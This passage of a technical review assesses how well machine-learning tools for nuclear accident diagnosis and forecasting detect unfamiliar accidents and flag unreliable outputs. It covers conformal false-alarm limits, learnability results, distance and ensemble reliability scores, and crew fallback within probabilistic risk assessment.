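Detection rates differ sharply between accident families, which the overall rate does not show. The next table shows these differences, along with the results of a second experiment in which Aseeri withheld each of the four known families in turn and retrained the encoder on the other three. All results use a 5% limit with the margin.

| Unknown accident | False alarms on known accidents | Unknown runs detected |
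|---|---|---|
| Rod withdrawal, rod insertion, load rejection, letdown line break | 3.8% | About 100% each |
| Moderator dilution | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| LOCA, withheld | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| Steam generator tube rupture, withheld | 4.3% | 100% |
| Feedwater line break, withheld | 4.6% | 100% |
| Steam line break, withheld | 2.9% | 36.0% |

The conformal limit on false alarms held every time, but the probability of a missed detection ranged from zero to 91%. The average detection rate of 81% mostly reflects which accidents NPPAD includes. The tool detected 100% of the accidents in four families and 9% in the fifth, and it would have scored much lower if more of the families had been slow, subtle accidents.

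Even the 8.8% detection rate for moderator dilution was not stable across the five seeds. Its standard deviation was 19.7 points, and five percentages that average 8.8 can vary that much only if four are close to zero and the fifth is about 44. So one version of SCOPE detected nearly half of the dilutions and the other four detected almost none, although all five had the same false-alarm guarantee.

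The false-alarm rate and the missed-detection rate can't be calculated from each other, because false alarms involve known accidents and missed detections involve unknown ones. A tool that scored each run with a random number would meet a 5% false-alarm limit but miss 95% of unknown accidents.

Aseeri's comparison of scoring rules shows the same thing with realistic tools. Without the margin, four rules had false-alarm rates between 5.0% and 6.3%, but their detection rates ranged from 51% to 83%. One of the weaker rules detected 13% of letdown line breaks, compared with about 100% for the nearest-neighbour score. Aseeri chose the nearest-neighbour score based on this comparison, which used the unknown families, so the reported detection rates are probably somewhat optimistic.

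In a PRA, the limit is useful for sequences that begin with a known accident. Tube ruptures happen about 0.0018 times per reactor year, so a tool with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would reject one about once in 11,000 reactor years. An analyst could include that figure in the PRA and ask what the crew would do without a diagnosis. For an accident outside the known families, the analyst needs the missed-detection probability, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1 under the conformal limit.

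Even for known accidents, the limit covers only rejections, not wrong labels among the runs the tool accepts. SCOPE's accuracy on known test runs averaged 95.2% across five seeds, but four seeds scored at least 98%, so the fifth scored at most about 84%. The limit is also an average over all known families. If a quarter of the known runs were tube ruptures, a tool that rejected 20% of them and no other runs would still meet a 5% limit. Developers could calibrate each family separately, but the 142 runs probably include only about 20 feedwater line breaks, which is barely enough for a 5% limit and far too few for a 1% limit.

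### When a tool can learn to detect unknown accidents

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that no similar proof can bound missed detections without assumptions about the unknown cases. It calls detection learnable if some method, trained only on known examples, gets as close as desired to the best possible error rate as the number of examples grows. The method must do this for every unknown distribution under consideration. Detection is not learnable if those include all possible distributions.

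The main obstacle is that known and unknown accidents can produce the same readings. Suppose a pattern of readings appears in 30% of known accidents and 60% of unknown ones. The tool will raise false alarms if it rejects this pattern and miss unknown accidents if it accepts it. To make the fewest errors, it should reject the pattern when more than a third of all accidents are unknown, and accept it otherwise. More data on known accidents would not help, because neither that share nor the 60% can be estimated from them.

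Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data doesn't guarantee that detection can be learned, however complex the detector. An unknown accident might fall in a small gap between two training examples, and a finite number of examples can't rule that out.

The results are much better if unknown cases are always at least some fixed distance from known ones. Fang and colleagues found that, under fairly mild further conditions, nearest-neighbour detection then approaches the best possible performance as the data grow. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that developers can work out in advance how many examples they need if the known cases also lie within a bounded region, as readings from instruments with limited ranges do. These results help explain why SCOPE's nearest-neighbour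 score did so well on rod withdrawal, which changes the reactor's power quickly and distinctively. Fang and colleagues say detection may not be learnable when unknown cases are close to known ones, but they leave the question open.

However, the required distance depends on the unknown accidents, so developers can't measure it on known ones. For mild accidents, it probably doesn't exist. As steam and feedwater leaks get smaller and dilutions get slower, their readings all approach those of normal operation, so different accidents become arbitrarily similar. Mild accidents usually do less harm, but a slow dilution can become serious if nobody notices it.

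Changing the performance measure does not avoid the problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. SCOPE's score of 0.884 on NPPAD's unknown families therefore can't be assumed to hold for other unknown families.

Real detectors also usually measure distance between a network's internal features, which, as with prototypes, may leave out whatever would identify an unknown accident. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

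It is hard to tell whether SCOPE missed dilutions for this reason. Aseeri attributes the failure to physical similarity, but also presents a map of the encoder's output in which dilutions are in a largely separate region. A test from Li and colleagues could help. They trained a simple classifier on image-network features from both known and unknown cases, to see how well any detector using those features might do. If such a classifier could pick out dilutions from SCOPE's 32 numbers, the scoring rule would be at fault. If it couldn't, the same test could next be tried on the raw readings.

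Physical similarity seems to be only part of why the withheld steam line breaks were hard to detect. Aseeri notes that they share features with tube ruptures, and they were also the hardest accident to detect in Kim and colleagues' OpenMax experiments on a different simulator. But one of the OpenMax networks detected 99% of them, so the readings contained enough information, at least on that simulator. Developers can't simply keep whichever features worked best, though, because Li and colleagues found that the features most useful for detecting one set of unknown images made the detector worse on others.

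*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get a statistical guarantee that covers new classes. The method builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how likely the next animal they see is to be a new species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the total number of animals seen. If ten of 1,000 animals belong to species seen only once, the next animal has about a 1% chance of being a new species.

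The method of Xie and colleagues assumes that new classes appear in the same random sample as old ones. Simulated accidents violate this assumption, because people decide which types to simulate and how often. NPPAD has six categories with a single run each, out of 1,217 runs, so the Good–Turing estimate would be 0.5%. That estimate reflects only the lack of any severity to vary in those six categories. Records from real plants are closer to a random sample, but they contain very few serious accidents.

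### How exchangeability fails between simulator and plant

So far, the false-alarm limit has not been in doubt. In the SCOPE tests, exchangeability was almost guaranteed because the calibration and test runs came from the same simulations. NPPAD also varies the severity of each accident in steps, so the training set probably contained runs of the same accident at nearly the same severity as a given test run.

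A real accident would not come from that collection, and differences such as sensor noise and operator actions could raise the scores of many ordinary known accidents above the threshold. Something similar happened in Ifeanyi and Coble's study of cooling-water screens, where the alarm threshold from 2014 no longer worked in 2018.

SCOPE's safety margin would not detect this problem, because both halves of the calibration set come from the simulator. Aseeri states that the margin is a heuristic with no proof of its own and does not protect against arbitrary differences between the simulations and a particular plant.

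### What methods for shifted data could repair

Statisticians have extended conformal calibration to some kinds of distribution shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration score by the probability of its readings in use divided by their probability in the calibration data. The false-alarm limit then holds again if developers know this ratio and the relation between readings and plant state has not changed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar correction for a change in how common each class is. This could help nuclear tools because a PRA already contains estimates of how often different accidents happen.

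Suppose half of 142 calibration runs are small breaks and half are large, but 95% of breaks at real plants are small. Each small break gets a weight of 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, and each large one a weight of 0.1. Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is:

effective number of runs = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

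Here the result is about 78, which is too few for a 1% limit. The loss can be far greater when the ratio is large for some inputs. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one small region of inputs is 21 times as common in use as in calibration. With any bound that scales with the largest ratio, the calibration set is then in effect 21 times smaller, so SCOPE's 142 runs would count as about seven.

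Weighting can't help with readings that the simulator never produces, because calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero. It also can't correct for sensor drift. Developers would need examples of real accidents to estimate the ratio for accident readings, and they don't have any.

Other work bounds the harm that an unknown shift could do. The bound depends on the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that the false-alarm rate can rise by at most this distance. If the distance between simulator and plant were 0.1, a 5% limit would become 15%. For a method that keeps training the model as data arrive, a bound in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) would allow 30%.

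These bounds may be of little use in practice. Estimating the distance is impractical without knowing both distributions. If plant noise made real readings easy to tell from simulated ones, the distance between the readings would also be close to 1, and the bound would be meaningless. But the 15% bound needs only the distance between the scores, which could be much smaller. Plant staff could check this for ordinary reactor trips by comparing the scores of simulated and recorded trips.

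The most direct repair is to calibrate on data from real plants. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the limit nearly holds under slow drift if recent data get more weight, and after a sudden change once enough new data have accumulated. Aseeri similarly recommends recalibrating SCOPE periodically on recent runs that represent the plant. This is realistic for ordinary trips, because American pressurized-water reactors together have about 24 general transients a year and would supply the 99 runs needed for a 1% limit in about four years. Tube ruptures are so rare that the same reactors would take nearly 200 years to supply the 19 needed for a 5% limit, even if ruptures at different plants were exchangeable. Recalibrating on known types of accident would not provide a bound on missed detections for unknown types.

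## Distance from the training data as a measure of reliability

SCOPE rejects an accident when its readings lie too far from those in the training data. Other researchers have used distance to judge how much to trust any output of a machine-learning tool, including temperature estimates and forecasts, which can't be checked against a list of known accidents. If distance predicted errors well, an analyst could credit a tool only in accident sequences that resemble its training data. In tests on simulated accidents, distance has predicted some kinds of error well and others hardly at all.

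### Two ways to measure distance

Suppose a tool's training data contain two readings, reactor power and steam flow, each as a percentage of its full-power value. Both average 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and they rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.98. Two new pairs of readings arrive. In pair A, both are 95%. In pair B, power is 85% and steam flow is 75%.

An engineer would worry more about B than A, even though B is only 7 points from the average in a straight line and A is 21, because steam flow at this plant nearly always matches power. In B, power is 85% but steam flow is 75%, so some of the steam may be escaping before it reaches the flow meter, or the meter may be faulty. Checking each reading separately would not reveal the problem, because both are ordinary values.

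Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the readings normally vary together:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new set of readings, μ is the average of the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how closely the readings move together. With two readings, the formula becomes:

D² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) ÷ (1 − r²)

where u and v are the numbers of standard deviations by which the readings differ from their averages, and r is their correlation. For pair A, u and v are both 1.5, and D is 1.5. For pair B they are 0.5 and −0.5, and D is 5. Pair B is now more than three times as far away as pair A.

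Mahalanobis distance works best when the training data form a single oval cloud. If the plant had only ever run at 50% and 100% power, the average would be 75%, and a reading of 75% would have a distance of zero even though the training data contained nothing like it. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this mistake by measuring the distance from the new case to the closest training example, which here is 25 percentage points away. Its weaknesses are that developers must decide how many degrees of temperature count as much as one unit of pressure, and that a single odd training example makes every case near it appear well covered by the training data.

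### LADDR and the loss-of-flow test

Chen, Bao and Dinh (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, turned distance into a reliability score between 0 and 1. Their method is called LADDR, short for Laplacian distributed decay for reliability. It finds the training example nearest to the new case and calculates:

L = exp(−2D)

D has the same form as Mahalanobis distance, but LADDR measures it from the nearest training example instead of the average, and users choose how quickly reliability falls along each variable. They do this by setting an extrapolation diameter, γ (gamma), which is the width of the region around a training example where L is at least 20%. For a single variable, the formula is then equivalent to:

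L = 0.2^(2d ÷ γ)

where d is the distance from the training example. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a training example has the value 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.36. A new case at 0.68 is half a diameter away, so its reliability is 20%. At 0.59 it would be 45%, and at 0.86 only 4%.

These percentages measure resemblance to the training set, so a score of 45% does not mean the tool is right 45% of the time. Chen and colleagues call the score "relative reliability". They argue that a prediction should be rejected if too little training data supports it, even if it happens to be correct.

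The researchers tested LADDR on simulations of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho with two main coolant pumps. In each run, one pump slowed down and a control system sped up the other to compensate. A neural network used the total coolant flow and the coolant temperature above the core to estimate the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which plant instruments generally cannot measure. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10 °C of the simulated value. LADDR accepted estimates with a score above 0.5, a threshold the researchers describe as arbitrary.

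The team trained the network on a tenth of 1,024 runs in which the failing pump kept at least 52% of its normal speed. They then tested it on the remaining nine-tenths and on 250 runs in which the pump failed more severely, dropping to between 0% and 39% of normal speed.

| | Familiar pump failures | More severe pump failures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates accepted | 13,825 | 6,865 |
| Wrong estimates accepted | 635 | 400 |
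| Correct estimates rejected | 931 | 3,783 |
| Wrong estimates rejected | 4,084 | 3,487 |
| Peril | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Degradation | 6.3% | 35.5% |

Peril is the share of accepted estimates that are wrong, and degradation is the share of correct estimates that LADDR rejects. When the failures became more severe, peril rose only slightly, but degradation rose more than fivefold. LADDR rejected half of all estimates for the severe failures, and 52% of the rejected estimates were correct.

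Peril can also be misleading by itself. In the severe failures, LADDR rejected a larger share of the wrong estimates (90%, compared with 87%), and the wrong estimates it accepted fell from 3.3% to 2.8% of all estimates. Peril rose anyway because LADDR accepted so few correct ones. The frequency of each outcome in a given sequence would be more useful for a PRA. In the severe failures, the crew would get a correct estimate 47% of the time, a wrong one 3% of the time and none 50% of the time. An analyst would also need a failure probability for whatever the crew did without an estimate.

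Chen and colleagues deliberately used a poor network to show that LADDR could filter out the network's mistakes. About 24% of its estimates were wrong for the familiar failures and 27% for the severe ones, so it performed only slightly worse outside its training range. The test therefore does not show how LADDR would handle the more usual worry, a tool that is excellent on familiar cases and fails badly elsewhere.

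LADDR's distance measure probably caught 87% of the errors on familiar failures because it used fuel temperature as well as the two inputs. If the network's estimate differs from the temperature in the most similar training case, the distance increases. In effect, LADDR also compares the network's answer with a stored one. That is a sensible check near the training data, but further away there is no suitable stored answer to compare with.

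Choosing the diameter involves a trade-off. On the training data, widening the diameter for fuel temperature from 0.064 to 0.113 cut degradation from 10.5% to zero but raised peril from zero to 11.6%. Developers can tune the diameter, like the setting η in OpenMax, only on accidents they have simulated.

LADDR may also be harder to use with more variables than the three in this test. Covering every combination of ten values per variable would take 1,000 training examples for three variables and ten billion for ten. Physics rules out most of these combinations, but developers would probably still need far more training runs or much wider diameters, and wider diameters increase risk. Chen and colleagues planned to test LADDR with more variables.

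They also described the method in *Application of Out-of-distribution Detection for Reliability Determination of Machine Learning Predictions* (2023), where they point out that plant conditions can change gradually, so a once-suitable tool may become unsuitable. Their 2024 journal follow-up, *Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions used in nuclear power plant instrumentation*, cites statistical research on how wide a curve to place around each data point. Choosing this width is essentially the same problem as choosing the extrapolation diameter, and a method that set it from the data would leave less to the user's judgment. Manavi, Chen and Paglioni (2024), in *Investigating the Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions*, propose using the variance of each variable in the distance calculation. They also plan guidance on adjusting the score for the difficulty of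 each prediction, which distance alone does not measure.

### A forecaster for one severe accident

Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*. They built a neural network that imitates the system code MAAP but is meant to run much faster, so that analysts could study tens of thousands of variations of an accident. All 11,000 of their MAAP runs simulate one type of accident at an OPR1000, a Korean pressurized-water reactor. In this accident, the plant loses the water that cools its pumps and other equipment, and the seals of the main coolant pumps may then fail and leak. The runs differ in which safety systems work and when operators take emergency measures.

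The team trained the network on 9,900 runs and tested it on the other 1,100. In each test, the network received the first two and a quarter hours of ten plant variables and forecast the rest of a 72-hour accident in 15-minute steps. It used each forecast as an input for the next, so errors could build up. It also received the actual times when equipment started or failed and when operators acted. Forecasts from an earlier version of the network became useless when the team withheld later equipment changes and operator actions.

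To score each run, Jeong and colleagues compared the forecast with a flat line at each variable's average:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecast ÷ squared error of the flat line)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast worse than the flat line scores below 0. The typical run scored about 0.95. But across four versions of the network that differed only in their random training seed, an average of 3.8% of runs scored below 0. These were the bad failures the team wanted to detect.

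The detector averages the Mahalanobis distance between the forecast and the training data over the whole run. This measures how closely the forecast resembles a normal accident of this type, using only the network's own output. It probably works because a forecast that goes badly wrong drifts into combinations of pressure, temperature and water level that MAAP rarely or never produces. For the main version of the network, the distance identified bad failures with an AUROC of 0.895.

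The team also counted how often each variable left the middle 98% of its training values. That count was almost unrelated to the size of the error, as the power and steam flow example would suggest. In a check on an earlier version of the network, nearest-neighbour distance correlated more closely with error (0.79) than Mahalanobis distance did (0.70). The training data may therefore not form a single oval cloud. However, this check used the true MAAP results, which would not be available in practice.

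Jeong and colleagues used half of the test runs to set a cutoff, the distance below which 40% of those runs fell. In the other half, they accepted any run below the cutoff and sent the rest to MAAP. Averaged over the four versions, this rule accepted 36.8% of runs, none of which was a bad failure. The table shows the results for the main version.

| | All 550 runs | 202 accepted runs |
|---|---|---|
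| Bad failures | 18 (3.3%) | 0 |
| Violations of a core-exit temperature criterion | 117 (21.3%) | 26 (12.9%) |

Accepting 202 runs at random would have let through six or seven bad failures on average, so the distance clearly contained useful information. But the rule had to send 348 runs to MAAP to catch 18 bad failures, so about 95% of the runs it rejected were not bad failures. Looser rules based on distances in the training data accepted between five and eight bad failures in each version.

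None of the 202 accepted runs was a bad failure, but the long-run rate may not be zero. If it were 1.5%, a sample of this size would still contain no bad failures about 5% of the time. The team calls this 1.5% bound nominal because they chose the 40% level after comparing several rules on the same runs. They recommend settling the whole procedure before testing it on new simulations.

The results for core-exit temperature are much weaker. This is the temperature of the coolant leaving the core, and it shows whether the core is overheating. Jeong and colleagues counted a violation in any of these cases:

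- The forecast peak was wrong by more than 100 °C.
- The forecast and MAAP both reached 1,204 °C, but more than an hour apart.
- Only one of them reached 1,204 °C.

On average, 8.8% of accepted runs had a violation, ranging from about 4% to 13% across the four versions. Distance hardly predicted these errors, with an AUROC of 0.579, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

The rule can miss serious errors partly because it averages distance over almost three days, so a large error lasting an hour has little effect. A wrong forecast can also look like a normal accident. Suppose the core overheats 16 hours into the accident but the network predicts 19 hours. The training data contain many runs in which overheating starts later, so the forecast might be close to one of them throughout. It would still mislead anyone who used it to decide how long the crew had to restore cooling.

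The same run can even fail under one of the two definitions and pass under the other. The run with the lowest R² had a peak core-exit temperature error of 39 °C, well within the tolerance. An analyst therefore can't apply a single failure probability from this study to every use of the forecaster. The relevant probability depends on which forecast value the crew would act on and how large an error would change their decision.

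Jeong and colleagues recommend their network for offline studies, where analysts can send doubtful cases to MAAP. They state that the network is not a tool for real-time decisions and that their distance measure is not a safety gate. They make no claim about other accidents, plants or codes. Every test run belonged to the same accident type as the training runs, so the study does not show whether the distance rule would reject a tube rupture or a large pipe break.

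### Why unfamiliar and wrong are different

These results fit a broader argument by Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define a model's scope as the inputs for which it gives the right answer, and they argue that a monitor for a safety system should reject inputs outside that scope. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector instead rejects inputs that don't resemble the training data, as a proxy for the inputs the model gets wrong.

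The inputs that are unfamiliar to a model only partly overlap with those it gets wrong. A model may generalise well enough to be right about an unfamiliar input. In the LADDR test, the network was right for 3,783 of the estimates that LADDR rejected from severe pump failures. A model may also be wrong about a familiar input. The accident forecaster was wrong about core-exit temperature in runs that passed the distance rule, and the networks of Wood and colleagues missed nearly all breaks at a steam generator's outlet even at the plant they had been trained on. A tool becomes less useful when correct answers are rejected and can become dangerous when wrong ones are accepted.

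To find out how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector for image classifiers, which they could do because they knew which images came from outside the training distribution. They ran 54 tests with three kinds of unfamiliar image: those from new classes, those with changes such as blur or brightness, and those altered on purpose to fool the classifier.

In tests with new classes, the classifier was wrong about every image the perfect detector rejected, because it had no correct label to give. But in more than half of these tests, the detector let through over 7% of the classifier's errors, all on familiar images. In tests with altered images, it missed an even larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

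There is no obvious point at which images become out-of-distribution as their brightness changes. One classifier correctly labeled 94% of the original images, 80% after a moderate change in brightness, 55% after a larger change and 38% after the largest. The same problem arises in a nuclear plant when a pump slows to 50% of its speed, then 45%, then 40%.

When an accident is missing from a classifier's list of labels, any label the classifier gives will be wrong, so it should always reject the input. Distance from the training data is a reasonable guide to when to reject, if the accident looks different enough. It is a less reliable guide for tools that estimate temperatures or forecast pressures, because these can be right about an accident that was not in their training data.

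Chen and colleagues take roughly the view that a correct answer far from the training data is just luck and that nobody should rely on it. This is a good reason for caution about any single answer, but a PRA has to estimate what would happen in an accident, including the effect of withholding correct help. In the severe pump failures, LADDR removed more than a third of the correct estimates. Whether this makes the plant safer depends on how well the crew would do without them.

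Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how many of a model's errors they catch. Six monitors ranked differently when tested on detecting unfamiliar images than when tested on detecting errors, so the wrong test could lead developers to choose the wrong monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to camera-based aircraft landing, adopts the same distinction. Both tests are easy to run with labelled images, but for a rare nuclear accident developers can compare a model's answers only with simulated ones.

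One easy improvement is to remove examples that the model gets wrong before using the training data to define the safe region. One of the image classifiers got only 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, but these tended to be outliers that made the safe region much larger. Removing such images raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision. The gain might be larger for a tool that makes more mistakes on its training data.

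### Ensembles and other estimates of uncertainty

Distance from the training inputs is the same for every network trained on the same data, however good or bad the network is. An alternative is to look at how much the network's answer would change if training had gone slightly differently. Networks that fit the same examples tend to agree near those examples and may disagree elsewhere. If M networks give the answers μ₁ to μ_M, a common measure of their disagreement is the standard deviation:

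σ = √(average of μₘ² − (average of μₘ)²)

For example, σ is 8.2 °C if three networks estimate a fuel temperature of 640, 650 and 660 °C, but only 0.8 °C if they estimate 649, 650 and 651 °C.

*Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins* (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2023) compares three ways to produce such a set of answers, again for pump failures at Experimental Breeder Reactor II. A deep ensemble trains several separate networks, ten in this study, from different random starting values. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and repeats each calculation many times, switching off a different random selection of the network's units each time. Langevin sampling adds random noise during training and keeps hundreds of the slightly different networks that result. Dropout is the easiest to add to an existing tool, while a ten-member ensemble takes about ten times as much training as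 a single network.

The tool rejects an estimate when σ exceeds a threshold. The evaluation then measures whether the rejected estimates had large errors, rather than whether the cases were familiar. This is close to what Guérin and colleagues recommend. Wang and colleagues considered using the range of each input to decide which cases the training data covered, but rejected this method because it ignores the physical connections between inputs.

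The first experiment used a simple network trained on 42 simulated runs. The threshold was the value of σ that 99% of the training estimates stayed below. Across 13 new runs, dropout rejected 98% of the estimates with large errors, and 3% of the estimates it accepted were wrong. In the three most unfamiliar runs, where the second pump never sped up to compensate, it accepted only six of 3,815 wrong estimates.

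In those three runs, dropout also rejected 98 of the 186 correct estimates. The predicted temperature sometimes came close to the true value without following the true trend. Wang and colleagues argue that the tool should reject such estimates anyway. These runs best support the view that a correct estimate can be luck, because almost all of the network's other estimates were wrong.

The threshold from the training data worked much less well in the second experiment, which used more complicated accidents and a network designed for sequences. One type of ensemble accepted 3,968 estimates, and 978 of them (25%) counted as wrong. When Wang and colleagues instead allowed errors of up to 1.5 °C, none of the same 3,968 estimates was wrong. A reported failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the size of error that counts as a failure.

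With the new tolerance, the ensemble still rejected 1,805 correct estimates. Raising the uncertainty threshold reduced this number to 86, and the ensemble accepted only three wrong ones. But Wang and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 14 runs on which they measured its performance, and it was far above any uncertainty in the training data. They advise caution with such thresholds.

Ensembles had the highest AUROC in this experiment, close to 1, compared with just over 0.96 for Langevin sampling. Their uncertainty estimates were much worse in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which trained networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. A ten-member ensemble had a lower average error than dropout (2.9% against 4.5%), but the true result fell within its uncertainty range at only 42% of time steps, compared with 100% for dropout. The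 ten networks had converged on nearly the same answer and shared the same error.

That test had only five held-out simulations, and a bumper is very different from a reactor. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that dropout can considerably underestimate uncertainty, so there is no reason to expect dropout to do better in general. The comparison does show that developers can't choose a method by its reputation, and that σ may be small only because the networks have made the same mistake.

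Networks in a nuclear tool can share mistakes that come from the system code they learn from. If all ten networks learn from one code that slightly overestimates core cooling, all ten may underestimate the temperature and agree closely. Distance from the code's output would not reveal the error either. Developers could expose some such errors by training some networks on MAAP and others on a different severe-accident code, such as MELCOR. The networks would then tend to disagree where the codes do, although errors common to both codes would remain hidden.

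## Fallback when a tool's output is rejected

A warning that an accident is unlike an AI tool's training data makes a plant safer only if the crew or another system then does the right thing in time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) says developers need a plan for responding to alerts before they put an AI system into use. The plan should cover the immediate action, how to assess the alert and how to fix the underlying problem. In a nuclear accident, the immediate action is to switch to a fallback, and a PRA has to consider how often that would fail.

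### From a warning to a safe action

Six steps lead from unusual readings to a safe action, and any of them can fail.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The tool measures how unusual the readings are | Sensors fail, or the accident looks like a known one |
| Threshold | The score passes the limit | The limit is too high, or the score passes it late |
| Rejection | The tool withdraws its diagnosis | An earlier diagnosis stays on the screen |
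| Notice | The crew see and understand the warning | They miss it among other alarms, or don't believe it |
| Transfer | The fallback takes over | The crew are unprepared, or the accident has disabled the backup system |
| Action | The fallback does what is needed | Too little time is left |

Each step also takes time. Suppose a plant has lost all feedwater, the crew must start feed and bleed within 30 minutes, and they need 20 minutes to diagnose the accident and respond. If they first wait five minutes for the tool, about as long as SCOPE took to reject most unknown accidents, they have five minutes to spare instead of ten. If they wait 12 minutes, they run out of time. They can avoid the delay by starting their own diagnosis at once and treating the tool as a second opinion, but the tool then saves them less time in accidents it recognises.

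Several steps can fail for the same reason. A loss of electrical power, for example, might disable some sensors, the computer that runs the tool and the pumps that the fallback needs. Multiplying separate failure probabilities for the six steps would then overstate the fallback's reliability.

### The risk in an unseen accident

Let d be the probability that the crew receive a warning in an accident missing from the tool's training data. Let b be the probability that they fail to prevent core damage after a warning, and m the probability that they fail after confident wrong advice. Then:

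failure probability = d × b + (1 − d) × m

In an invented example, b is 0.05 and m is 0.5. The table uses two detection rates from the SCOPE tests, one for five families of unknown accidents combined and one for moderator dilution alone. It assumes that a crew with no tool would do as well as one that had received a warning.

| | d | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 0.05 |
| Tool with the overall detection rate | 0.83 | 0.13 |
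| Tool with the rate for moderator dilution | 0.088 | 0.46 |

The tool makes this crew more likely to fail in an unseen accident, even with the better detection rate. Perfect detection would only bring the failure probability back to 0.05, because a warning of "unknown accident" includes no guidance on what to do. The warning could help a crew that was about to mistake the accident for a familiar one, and b would then be lower than the failure probability without a tool.

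The tool can still lower the plant's total risk if it helps enough in known accidents. Let K and U be how many times a year known and unseen accidents reach a point where core damage depends on the crew. Let g be the crew's failure probability in known accidents when they have the tool. If they would fail with probability b in either kind of accident without it, the tool lowers total risk when:

K × (b − g) > U × (1 − d) × (m − b)

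Suppose the tool rejects 5% of known accidents. The crew fail 5% of the time when it rejects an accident, as they would without the tool, and 1% of the time when it accepts one. Then g is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.012. The tool lowers total risk if K is more than about twice U at a detection rate of 0.83, or more than about 11 times U at a rate of 0.088. Analysts can estimate part of U, because the PRA lists many accidents that are missing from the training data, but the rest consists of accidents that nobody has thought of.

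Making crews better at catching the tool's mistakes could help more than improving detection. Lowering m from 0.5 to 0.1 would cut the added failure probability in an unseen accident by a factor of nine at any detection rate d. Raising d from 0.088 to 0.83 would cut it by a factor of only about five.

Detection rates from tests also overstate d, because a warning only helps if it reaches the crew in time. If the crew overlooked one warning in 20, a detection rate of 0.83 would give a d of 0.79, and the failure probability would rise from 0.127 to 0.145. But an accident that the tool misclassifies as a tube rupture may also look like one to the crew. They might have made the same mistake without the tool, so comparing the result with 0.05 could exaggerate the harm.

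### What could take over

| Fallback | Does it need a diagnosis? | Typical speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators with procedures | For some actions | Minutes | The tool may have misled or delayed them |
| Protection system | No | Seconds | It performs only the actions its designers automated |
| Conventional controller | No, but it may need an accurate plant model | Seconds to a minute | The model may not fit a damaged plant |
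| Physics code | Usually | Minutes to days | Someone has to enter the details of the accident |
| Another AI model | Usually | Seconds | It may make the same mistakes |

A protection system shuts down the reactor or starts emergency pumps when a measurement such as pressure passes a fixed limit. It can respond to an accident that nobody has simulated, as long as the accident pushes one of those measurements past its limit. But it mostly handles the first actions in an accident, and the crew handles later ones, such as feed and bleed. The PRA already credits the protection system, so analysts can't count it again as the tool's fallback.

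A physics code is a more natural fallback for engineers than for a control room crew. *GURU* (2026), which describes AI for engineering work including microreactor design, uses learned models to speed up calculations and rank options, but relies on validated physics for confirmation and decisions. Sending doubtful accident forecasts to MAAP follows the same principle. During a real accident, however, someone would have to enter which pipe had broken and how badly, and the crew may not know. If they had time, staff could simulate many possible accidents and look for the best match.

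A second AI classifier would be a fast fallback, but if it were trained on the same simulations, it would lack the same accident labels as the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the general point that redundancy gives limited protection against correlated faults and design flaws, which are both common in learned components. It recommends backups that use different algorithms or sensors.

### NAMAC's discrepancy checker

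The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system, or NAMAC, has a fallback built in. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, designed it to advise operators and tested it on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II. When one of the reactor's two main pumps slows down, NAMAC works as follows:

1. A neural network estimates the peak fuel temperature from three sodium temperatures.
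2. NAMAC lists possible ways to speed up the other pump.
3. A second network forecasts the fuel temperature for each option.
4. NAMAC ranks the options and recommends the best one. If none is safe, it recommends a scram, or rapid shutdown.
5. After the operators act, a discrepancy checker compares the forecast with what happens. If the difference is too large, it alerts them and recommends a scram.

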